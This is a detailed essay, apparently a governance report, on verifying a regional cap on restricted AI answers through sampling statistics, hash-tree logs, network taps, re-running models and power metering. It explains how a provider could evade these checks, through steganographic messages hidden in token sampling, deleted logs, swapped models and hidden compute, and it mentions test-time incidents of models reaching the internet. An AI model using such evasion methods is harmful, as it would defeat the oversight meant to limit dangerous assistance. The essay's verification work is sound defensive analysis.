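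Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is, because $3/n$ is the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, not an estimate of the true rate. Similarly, a provider that supplied nothing restricted still gets a high bound if the auditor reads only a few answers.

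The rule has a big advantage over the Rogan–Gladen correction because it doesn't require an estimate of the classifier's miss rate or false-alarm rate. But it does require a complete set of records to sample from, a selection the provider can't predict or influence, and reviewers who can recognise restricted answers.

The auditor should also sample individual answers rather than whole accounts, and look at the surrounding conversation only for context. Suppose $J$ has a million accounts with 200 requests each, and ten of them received nothing but restricted answers, 2,000 in all. A random sample of 300,000 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 2,000. If the auditor instead sampled 1,500 whole accounts, reviewers would read the same number of answers, but the chance of including any of the ten accounts would be only about 1.5%.

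### The invented case in full

Suppose first that the provider blocks everything its classifier flags and has no licensed users in $J$. Blocked answers don't count, so any restricted answers that reached users are among the unflagged ones, which make up nearly all of the 200 million. The share to rule out is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{200{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000},$$

and the rule of three requires $3 \times 100{,}000 = 300{,}000$ clean samples.

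If the rule counts answers to licensed laboratories towards the cap, instead of exempting them, and the provider has already counted 1,500, the cap leaves room for only 500 answers that the classifier missed. The share the audit must rule out falls to 1 in 400,000, which requires 1.2 million clean samples.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the restricted answers they read, a clean sample is weaker evidence, and the auditor has to divide the planned sample size by 0.8 to compensate.

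| Already counted | Left for misses | Clean samples, perfect reviewers | Clean samples, reviewers who catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 300,000 | 375,000 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 1,900 | 100 | 6 million | 7.5 million |

The auditor can measure the reviewers' catch rate by secretly adding known restricted answers to their pile. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted answers, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, so a cautious auditor would divide by 0.72 rather than 0.80. The planted answers also have to resemble the disguised ones that real users receive, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

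At one minute per answer, 300,000 samples would take about 11 full-time reviewers a quarter to check, and 1.5 million would take about 55. A large AI company could afford that for one country. It would be much harder for 50 countries, each with its own cap, because the sample size barely depends on how many requests a country sends. A country with a tenth of $J$'s traffic and a tenth of $J$'s cap would need just as many samples.

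Proving full compliance with a ban this way is almost impossible. If only one of 200 million answers were restricted, the auditor would have to read 190 million of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

#### When the sample is not clean

Every sample so far has contained no restricted answers, but an honest provider can't count on that. Suppose the classifier missed 400 restricted answers, a fifth of the cap. A sample of 300,000 would then have a 45% chance of containing at least one. If it contains exactly one, the 95% upper bound rises to about 3,160, which is above the cap, so the provider can't prove compliance even though it complied.

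A larger sample makes this less likely because the auditor can find a few restricted answers and still pass the provider. With a million samples and perfect reviewers, the upper bound stays below 2,000 if reviewers find up to four restricted answers, so the provider with 400 misses would pass about 95% of the time. The minimum sample is therefore a poor choice for a provider that expects some misses. The parties have to agree on the sample size in advance, because otherwise a provider could keep adding samples and stop as soon as the result looked good.

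### Could an AI model read everything?

Sampling might seem unnecessary if a strong AI model can review all the traffic. Anthropic ran a similar review after discovering that its biological classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message they had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

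This is good evidence that obvious misuse was rare. But it doesn't give an upper bound, because the result depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, and The Next Web describes no random check of unflagged exchanges. Even if a random sample of 30,000 unflagged exchanges had contained no misuse, Sonnet 5 could still have missed up to about 13,300 cases. Lowering that limit to 100 would have required a sample of about 4 million, also with no misuse.

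An even larger scan at Anthropic included a partial check for missed cases. Anthropic had already found four incidents in which models reached the internet during testing, and it searched about 481 million transcripts for more. A simple first stage passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review, and the scan found all four known incidents again. That is reassuring, but four is a very small sample. If each catch is independent, a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

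A model could still do most of the reading in a random audit, and people could check the answers it marks. The auditor would measure the model's catch rate with planted answers, just as it would for human reviewers. But the reviewing model should be quite different from the classifier, since two similar systems may miss the same answers.

### Reading mostly the suspicious answers

The classifier has already scored every answer, so reading 300,000 answers about recipes and spreadsheets seems wasteful. An auditor could concentrate on those with the highest scores. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a first stage that uses little compute passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second stage, and that split is a natural dividing line.

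In $J$, that would leave 20 million high-scoring answers and 180 million low-scoring ones. Suppose everyone accepts that at most 5% of restricted answers have low scores. To show that the total number of restricted answers is below 2,000, the auditor then has to show that fewer than 1,900 high-scoring answers are restricted. That takes about 32,000 clean samples, a reduction of almost 90%.

The saving depends entirely on the 5% figure. If 34% of restricted answers actually have low scores, the same clean sample is compatible with about 2,900 restricted answers in total. Without an agreed figure, the auditor has to allow for the worst case, in which all 2,000 restricted answers have low scores. Ruling that out takes 270,000 samples from the low-scoring traffic, and ruling out the other mixtures takes 30,000 from the high-scoring traffic, which brings the total back to 300,000.

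Tests on known examples can't show that the classifier is reliable, because people in $J$ may disguise their requests in ways the test writers did not think of. Sampling high-scoring answers more heavily is still a good way to find violations, but it reduces the work of proving compliance only if the verifier already trusts the classifier.

### Adding requests placed in the wrong country

All these samples come from traffic that the provider has attributed to $J$. They provide no information about users in $J$ whose requests the provider has placed elsewhere. The full upper bound therefore has three parts:

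$$U = \text{answers already counted} + \text{bound on misses} + \text{allowance for misplaced requests}.$$

In the earlier example, the provider wrongly attributed 5 million of $J$'s requests to other countries. The table shows how the result changes with the share of those requests that received restricted answers, if reviewers catch 80% and 1,500 licensed answers are already counted.

| Restricted answers per million misplaced requests | Allowance for misplaced requests | Left for misses | Clean samples needed |
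|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 450 | 1.7 million |
| 60 | 300 | 200 | 3.75 million |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | No sample is enough |
| 400 | 2,000 | Less than 0 | No sample is enough |

At 10 per million, misses are the main problem, and the provider can address them by paying for more review. At 100 per million or more, location errors use up the rest of the cap, so more review doesn't help.

Rates that high are plausible for users who hide where they are. In the orthopoxvirus case, the relay's customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, through anonymising infrastructure in the United States. Anthropic does not report how many of the answers would be restricted under a rule like the invented one. But if a relay like this delivered 20,000 answers to $J$ and one in ten was restricted, it alone would reach the quarterly cap.

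Checking location whenever the classifier flags a request would shrink the allowance, since only requests that are both assigned to the wrong place and missed by the classifier would go uncounted. At 1,000 restricted answers per million, a classifier with a 10% miss rate would leave 500 uncounted, and one with a 34% miss rate would leave 1,700. The higher figure may be more realistic, since people who hide their location may also disguise their questions.

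The allowance is also less certain than the bound on misses, because it depends on judgement as well as sampling. Even if the provider could defend both at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each would need 97.5% confidence, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 3.7.

### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

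Nuclear inspectors also have to decide whether a small discrepancy in a large flow is an error or a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary says that "it is not possible to provide absolute assurance" and sets credible assurance as the goal instead. Four of the agency's concepts correspond to parts of an audit of AI use.

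Material unaccounted for is the difference between the amount a plant should hold according to its records and the amount inspectors measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 120 kg left, so if inspectors find 118 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The cause may be theft, measurement error or material stuck in pipes. A large plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and can measure it only to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, a problem much like the false alarms in $J$.

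A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses. For plutonium the agency uses 8 kg, so the uncertainty at the large plant would equal ten significant quantities. The agency therefore supplements accounting with cameras, seals and inspections.

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors will notice if someone diverts a given amount. For the audit in $J$, it is the chance of finding at least one restricted answer. With 300,000 samples, that chance is 95% if the provider delivered 2,000 restricted answers and 99.8% if it delivered 4,000.

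Timeliness is how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The agency's goal is about a month for separated plutonium and about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

AI use differs from nuclear material on three of these points. There is no stock of answers to measure, so the auditor can only put a bound on how many went uncounted. The cap of 2,000 has no physical basis, unlike the 8 kg figure, so nobody can say whether 500 undetected answers would be dangerous. A user can act on an answer at once, but a quarterly audit may find it three months later.

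More frequent audits would give results sooner, but they are expensive. If the auditor spread the 300,000 samples evenly over 13 weeks, a clean sample in any week would still be consistent with up to 2,000 restricted answers that week. To show that each week stayed within a thirteenth of the cap, the auditor would need 300,000 samples every week.

A late audit may still deter violations. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to discourage states from diverting material, though it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The risk of a penalty months later might be enough to deter a provider, but it would matter less to a user in $J$ who already has the answer.

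### How much doubt justifies an accusation

A provider that fails to prove it stayed under the cap has not necessarily broken it. Suppose that reviewers read a million random answers from $J$ and make no mistakes, and that nothing else counts towards the cap. If the true total were exactly 2,000, they would expect to find ten restricted answers.

- With up to four finds, the 95% upper bound is below 2,000, and the evidence supports compliance.
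- With 16 or more, a total within the cap would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, and the evidence supports an accusation.
- With between five and 15, the evidence does neither.

The middle range is wide, corresponding to best estimates between 1,000 and 3,000 restricted answers. The rule has to specify in advance who has the burden of proof in that range. If the provider must prove compliance, it would fail with seven finds. If the verifier must prove a violation, the provider would face no penalty even with 14 finds.

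A sensible rule would treat a result in the middle range as grounds for a second, larger sample, with its size fixed in advance. The provider might refuse to supply it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a procedural violation, and that verifiers can presume the refusal indicates a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A verifier could then penalise the refusal without proving that the total exceeded the cap.

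The 5% limit on false accusations is a choice. A verifier that wanted at most a 1% chance of wrongly accusing a provider exactly at the cap would wait for 19 finds instead of 16, and would miss more real violations. Statistics can be used to estimate how often each threshold leads to either error, but not to decide how much of each a government should accept.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about this in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, while the United States asked for seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities for spying.

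In a hypothetical year with 100 suspicious tremors, one of them a secret test, three randomly chosen inspections would have a 3% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 7% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and even a modest risk of being caught might have deterred a test. But neither three nor seven followed from the science, and Daley describes both as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

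The two countries disagreed about more than inspections, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A regional cap could have a similar gap if governments agreed to count only the use that is easy to attribute and left out resellers and hidden users.

Daley also describes how each side used technical doubts. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of the ban assumed muffling would work well and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught.

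The rate of restricted answers among misplaced requests could be disputed in the same way under a regional cap. A party could assume 1,000 per million to make the cap look unverifiable, or 10 to make it look sound. Daley recommends that the parties test such doubts together, using threat models agreed beforehand, disclosed funding, independent replication and confidence intervals. For a regional cap, they could agree before the quarter begins on the confidence level, the sample size, how to estimate the rate of restricted answers and how to measure the reviewers' catch rate. That would prevent either side from choosing the assumptions after seeing the result.

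## Checking that no use was left out of the records

Every audit sample described so far comes from records that the provider kept, so an auditor could never draw an answer that the provider did not record, however large the sample. Suppose the provider logs 200 million answers from $J$, and an auditor reads 300,000 of them and finds nothing restricted, while one unlogged server delivers 5,000 restricted answers to a laboratory in $J$. The upper bound of 2,000 restricted answers is correct for the logged answers, but it does not bound the total that $J$ received, which is at least 5,000.

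No single document can establish that the records are complete. The provider has to go through each place an unrecorded answer could come from and show that it is closed or too small to matter.

| Gap in the records | How answers escape the count | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared servers | A copy of the model runs at a site the verifier doesn't know about | Chip tracking, informants, intelligence |
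| Internal use | Staff or contractors use tools that bypass the customer logs | A record of all traffic leaving the data centre |
| Reseller deployments | The reseller holds the logs, or keeps none | A comparison of the two companies' bills |
| Deleted entries | The provider logs an answer and later removes it | Commitments made before the deletion |
| A swapped model | The provider declares a large model but runs a smaller one, which frees computing power for unrecorded work | Re-running a sample of answers |

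Some of these gaps can occur by accident. For example, Anthropic ran contractor platforms without its biological classifiers for almost a year. These platforms were internal tools outside the normal customer service.

### Fixing the records with a hash tree

Deleted entries are the easiest omissions to detect. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, no publicly known method can find two different files with the same hash. A provider that sends the verifier a file's hash therefore commits itself to that file's contents without revealing them.

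A hash tree combines the hashes of many records into one. A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how. To join two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. If four answers have the hashes 17, 42, 68 and 05, the tree looks like this:

```
          08
        /    \
      45      39
     /  \    /  \
   17   42  68   05
```

The provider sends the verifier only the number at the top, 08, called the root. Later the verifier asks for the third answer. The provider sends it with two other numbers from the tree, 05 and 45. The verifier hashes the answer to get 68, joins 68 and 05 to get 39, and then joins 45 and 39 to get 08. This matches the root, so the provider has produced the answer it committed to. If it had edited the answer and the hash had become 69, the same steps would have led to 29 instead of 08.

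Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so the verifier needs only 28 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data, to check one answer out of 200 million.

The provider should send roots often. If it sends only one at the end of the quarter, it has three months to delete records first, while hourly roots leave it an hour. The verifier should choose its sample only after receiving the root. All verifiers should also compare roots, since a dishonest provider could build a different tree for each of them.

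A hash tree can't reveal an answer that the provider never logged. If the provider had left out the third answer from the start, it would have built a tree from 17, 42 and 05, and every check on that tree would have succeeded. The verifier needs evidence from another source to find such omissions.

### Receipts and bills

Users can provide evidence of missing records because they know which answers they received. Along with the usage record for each API answer, the provider could send the user a signed receipt containing the time, the entry number and a hash of the request and answer. The user could then check whether the answer was in the tree. If it was missing, the receipt would prove the omission.

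Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning so that they can tell whether it has changed when a customer sends it back. But these signatures only help the provider recognise its own text. No company in Ansari's inventory issues certificates that let outsiders check which request and model produced each answer.

The users who matter most won't complain if their requests are missing from the records. A weapons laboratory that received 300 restricted answers, for example, has a strong reason to throw its receipts away. The verifier could open its own accounts, send test requests and check the receipts against the records. If the provider left out one entry in 1,000 at random, about 3,000 test requests would probably expose it. But this test would fail if the provider left out only one favoured customer, because all the test requests would be in the records.

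Comparing the records with bills is another check, and it works well for large omissions. Suppose $J$'s 200 million answers average 1,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens. The bills should total $2 million. If the provider left out a reseller with a tenth of the traffic, $200,000 of revenue would have no matching records, and an accountant would notice. Leaving out 2,000 answers would leave only $20 unmatched. Free and internal use may not be billed at all.

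### Accounting for every chip-hour

Records can also be checked against a data centre's computing capacity, without relying on customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of everything the chips do. A verifier confirms the register, partly by re-running some of the declared work. The operator then argues that the declared work uses so much of the data centre's capacity that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

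Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and so has 21.6 million chip-hours available over a 90-day quarter. The provider has receipts for 21.3 million and attributes the other 300,000 to idle time, repairs and failures. The verifier can't check that explanation.

That may be good enough for a rule about training. The revoked US executive order required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform that many, so such a run could not fit in the missing 300,000 hours.

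Enforcing a regional cap requires far more accurate records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes that a recent AI chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second across all the users it serves. At that speed, one chip would take about 17 minutes to generate 2,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. The missing 300,000 hours would be enough for more than two billion such answers. Even if the register were accurate to within 0.01%, the unrecorded time could still be enough for over 15 million.

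Scher and Thiergart recognise that monitoring inference is difficult because the verifier has to know about all of it. They suggest keeping the model's weights inside one data centre with strong security, then watching that data centre closely. For a cap on delivered answers, the best place to watch is the data centre's connection to the outside world.

### Recording the traffic itself

However little computing power an answer takes, it has to leave the building to reach a user. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* therefore proposes devices called network taps on every connection between the AI servers and the outside. Its first author develops the idea into a full verification system in a working draft, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The basic procedure has five steps:

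1. Traffic passes through the tap at a point inside the data centre where customers' encryption has already ended.
2. The tap overwrites details that the provider could use to smuggle out messages, such as port numbers and the exact timing of each packet. Both sides contribute to the random replacement values, so neither controls them.
3. The tap hashes the contents in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
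4. The provider stores the original traffic.
5. The verifier later picks hashes at random. For each one, the provider must supply the matching traffic to a secure facility, which re-runs the model to see whether it produces the same output.

The provider and the verifier don't have to trust each other's chips. A passive optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the provider a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the provider can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifier can use another splitter to check that the provider's equipment passed the hashes on unchanged. Both sides can inspect a piece of glass, but electronics are harder to trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only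 with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya's draft addresses a problem similar to enforcing a regional cap. The hardest violation it considers is a provider secretly running an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as giving CBRN help to people without approval. The secure facility would sit inside the provider's data centre and contain at least three small computer clusters. The provider, the verifier and a third party would each trust one of them. The clusters would all receive the same data, and a result could leave the facility only if their outputs matched.

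If the provider can't supply traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the re-run gives a different output, the provider may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya doesn't specify a procedure for investigating mismatches but argues that the parties must agree on one beforehand, because otherwise a cheating provider could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

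#### What exists and what it would cost

Nobody has built the complete system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* reports only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Many of the components exist, however. For example, the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic, and university researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from traffic at full speed.

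Storage looks affordable. The paper estimates that a year of outgoing traffic from a data centre with 100,000 chips would fill 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that about 200 bytes of packaging are stored with every token. Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the whole verification system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has measured the actual cost.

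#### How many checks a small violation needs

Network taps would greatly improve audits of a cap, because the auditor could draw samples from the tap's hashes instead of the provider's log. The hashes would include any answer missing from the log, since it would still have passed through the network.

The hashes have no country label, though, so the auditor would have to sample the provider's traffic worldwide. In the running example, that traffic is 5.2 billion answers a quarter: 200 million from $J$ and 5 billion that the provider attributes to other countries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates that 3,200 random checks would detect a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence. In the example, 0.1% is about 5 million answers. To rule out 2,000 missing answers with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 7.8 million random checks that all found no misreporting.

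Machines would do the checking. At the speed assumed earlier, re-running 7.8 million answers would take about 1,100 chip-hours. The software for exact re-runs is slower than that today, but the computing time could be manageable. People would still have to decide which of the recorded answers were restricted.

A harder problem is that data centres also send out software files, maintenance traffic and other data. A restricted answer inside an encrypted file would not be recognisable as an answer. The provider would therefore have to account for all the data that left the building, and Cankaya lists as an open question whether this is feasible.

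#### Messages hidden inside ordinary answers

A provider could also hide an unrecorded answer inside recorded ones. A language model chooses each token partly at random from several plausible ones, and a dishonest provider could use those choices to encode a secret message. Re-running the model with the same random numbers exposes most of this, but the check has to tolerate small rounding differences, so the provider could still hide about 0.1 bits of information per token.

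*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that, at worst, about 40 megabits a second could be smuggled out of a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips. The paper's concern is model theft, and at that rate a one-terabyte model would take under three days. The text of 2,000 answers, about 8 megabytes, would take less than two seconds. A provider that sent messages by faking hardware failures could send only about one kilobit a day, or roughly one answer a month.

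The recipient has to know how to decode the message, so this method is of little use to a company serving ordinary customers. It might be useful to a provider that is secretly helping a foreign weapons programme.

All data leaving the servers must also pass through the tap. Servers can leak information through radio signals or power lines, and Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits a second than to eliminate them. Stealing a model would then be very slow, but at one kilobit a second, 2,000 answers would leak in about 18 hours.

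### Did the answer come from the declared model?

A tap still captures an answer if the provider swaps the model, and the cap counts restricted answers whichever model produced them. Model identity matters mainly because it affects the other checks. If the provider declares a large model but runs one that needs a tenth of the computing power, it can use nine-tenths of the chip-hours on its receipts for other work.

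A checker can give the declared model the same request and compare the answers, but they can differ even when the declared model produced both. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Occasionally, that tiny change makes the model choose a different token, after which the two answers may diverge completely.

One solution is to reproduce the original calculation exactly, rounding included. Cankaya argues that this requires a record of the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, using software not yet optimised for speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that gives identical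 results however many requests the chips process at once, supposedly with little loss of performance.

Another method, called DiFR, allows for small differences and tests whether they are too large to have an innocent cause. The verifier runs the declared model over the recorded answer in a single pass, which is much faster than generating a new answer, and checks whether the model would have produced the recorded tokens. According to Cankaya, DiFR can also detect whether the provider stored the weights with less precision than it declared, a common way to save money.

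Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace re-running, but they are still slow. In Cankaya's summary, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a fairly small model over 2,048 tokens. Secure hardware could also attest which model is running. Ansari found that none of the four large services offered such attestation for its AI models, although Nvidia's recent chips support it.

None of these methods can find a missing record. They test answers that the provider or a tap has already recorded.

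### What a power meter can rule out

A power meter on a chip's electricity supply would be harder for the provider to manipulate, because every calculation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much hidden computation such a meter could miss. They express this amount, $\beta$, as a share of what the chip could do in the same period if it ran the declared kind of work at full speed. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to half that maximum.

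The difficulty is that the energy cost of a calculation varies. On the Nvidia A100 chip that they tested, one operation with 16-bit numbers cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the data. A cheater can do the declared work with cheap data, let the verifier assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. In simplified notation, the limit is

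$$\beta = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) + e}{r_{\text{hidden}}},\; (1-h)\,\gamma\right].$$

Here $h$ is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the energy cost of a hidden one. The term $e$ allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, spread over its full capacity. The first part of the formula is the energy left for hidden work. The second part is the time left, multiplied by how much faster hidden operations can run ($\gamma$).

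The cheater can choose $h$, so the verifier has to assume the worst value. With 8-bit hidden operations, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules and run twice as fast, the worst case is $h = 0.42$:

$$\frac{0.42 \times 1.09 + 0.132}{0.51} \approx (1-0.42)\times 2 \approx 1.16.$$

The meter alone can't rule out hidden work greater than the chip's declared capacity. Kimpson and colleagues then show how extra knowledge reduces the amount of work that could be hidden.

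| What the verifier adds | What changes in the formula | Worst-case $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| A check of the declared number format | Declared operations cost 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work to measure its energy | The uncertainty shrinks from 1.09 to an assumed 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| An assumption that hidden work resembles a real language model | A hidden operation costs at least 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
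| An assumption that the chip was already loaded and working | The uncertainty about idle power falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The second row also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which affects energy use. No deployable method can observe clock speed yet, and without it $\beta$ stays at about 1. The last two reductions depend on assumptions about the cheater. The third is reasonable, since the hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros and do no useful work, but the new energy figure comes from tests of only two setups based on one layer of one language model.

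The 1.16 might be too pessimistic, because a real schedule may not reach every worst case at once, so Kimpson and colleagues also tried to cheat the test themselves. They compared an honest run with one that used data that took less energy to process, and added hidden work to the second run until the energy use matched. The cheating run hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity and would have passed the test. All the figures come from a single chip model and its built-in energy counter, not an outside meter. The researchers do not yet have a formula for a whole data centre, where a cheater could choose how to spread the work across chips.

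Power measurement could still help to verify a limit on training, which needs huge amounts of computation, but it is almost useless for verifying a cap on answers. Even with $\beta$ at 0.059, a cheater could hide about 127 hours of work per quarter on one chip. At 2,000 tokens a second, that is roughly 900,000 answers. The A100 is older and slower, but a tenth of that speed would still allow 90,000. To rule out 2,000 hidden answers at the higher speed, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.00013 on one chip.

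### A provider backed by its own state

The checks described so far assume that the verifier knows where the provider's servers are and can put equipment there. A provider helped by its government could run the model at a secret site, force employees to keep quiet and obtain its suppliers' signing keys. Of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's inventory, only three are partly useful against such a provider: secure hardware that attests what it is running, signatures on models' reasoning and tool use, and rate limits.

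The two cryptographic mechanisms rank above most of the others because even a state would have to compromise the keys, or the system that issues them, to forge a signature. Rate limits get a partial rating because a large operator may still need someone else's platform to reach commercial scale. That dependence doesn't help with a regional cap, since the provider runs the platform and sets the limits itself.

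Some of the checks in this section would be harder for the provider's government to defeat. Once a verifier abroad has the root of a hash tree, that government can't change the records behind it. Taps would also give useful evidence if the verifier built its own hashing equipment, could inspect the splitters and had guards or cameras on site. Cankaya designed the system for rival states and assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, which means escaping detection every time. If each secret delivery had a 1% chance of exposure, 100 deliveries would have a 63% chance of exposing the state at least once. That risk might deter a state from supplying a weapons programme for years, but it would do little to prevent a single delivery of a few hundred answers.

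Secret sites are the biggest weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* leaves them out of scope. Scher and Thiergart think it is more promising to track AI chips from the factory than to search for hidden data centres, and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away. But chip tracking works best against large violations. DeepSeek has reported about 14,800 tokens a second from an eight-chip server. At that rate, one server could produce 2,000 answers in just over two minutes, and no chip register is likely to be accurate to a single server.

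People may notice AI use that equipment fails to record. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, and consider them the closest to ready. How well these methods work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A secret training run might involve hundreds of people, but a state might need only one engineer and a copy of the weights to deliver a few hundred restricted answers.

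The verifier's best long-term hope may be to make a stolen copy of the model useless. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them, and it would erase its secret keys if anyone tried to open the enclosure. A stolen copy would then not run on a secret server, provided that the model had been kept on such chips from the start and the enclosure could withstand attack by the state that owned the building. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect that early ones may have to compromise on security.

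## Proving the total without showing the conversations

Even with complete records, the verifier has to check that the restricted answers add up to less than the cap. It can't read everything, because users' conversations and identities, the model's weights and the details of the classifier have to stay secret.

Limits on computing power largely avoid this problem, whereas a regional cap requires a person or program to read the answers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that cloud companies could probably use billing and hardware data they already hold to tell what type of work a customer is doing and how much computing power it takes. More detailed checks would need direct access to the customer's code and data.

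The provider could give access to an auditor both sides trust, run the count in protected hardware, prove the total cryptographically, or split the calculation among several parties.

### An auditor inside the provider

The auditor works on the provider's premises, draws a random sample of answers from the committed records and has reviewers read them. The auditor then recomputes the total, and the verifier learns only whether the provider stayed under the cap. In the invented example, the reviewers would read only 0.15% of $J$'s answers, and their pay would be the main cost.

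AI companies have started to admit outsiders, though not to count what users receive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work with the company to assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see some internal evaluations, many transcripts from training and testing, and the raw reasoning of a handful of models. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment, will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and can take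 disputes to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Some of these terms would not work for a regional cap. If the provider could refuse access to particular records, it could refuse the ones that mattered, so the auditor would need a right to any record the random draw selected. Other terms are worth copying. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes six evaluators working inside OpenAI for four months, treats the right to explain publicly the limits of their work as essential. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims. Under a regional cap, one such claim would be "We delivered at most 2,000 restricted answers to $J$."

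An auditor is the only one of the four options a government could use for the whole job today, but everyone has to trust the same auditor. A rival state would not accept an auditor the provider had approved, and the provider would not let a rival state's inspectors read its customers' messages. Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find a third party that all the major powers would trust, so they propose giving the role to hardware.

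### A classifier and counter in protected hardware

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used an enclave, the common name for a trusted execution environment, to prove that an AI agent's answers had gone through a safety filter. Their system works as follows:

1. The developer publishes the code of a program that passes each request and answer through the filter.
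2. The enclave loads the program and computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The developer loads the agent as a secret input, so its design stays private.
4. For each answer, the enclave signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the request and answer.
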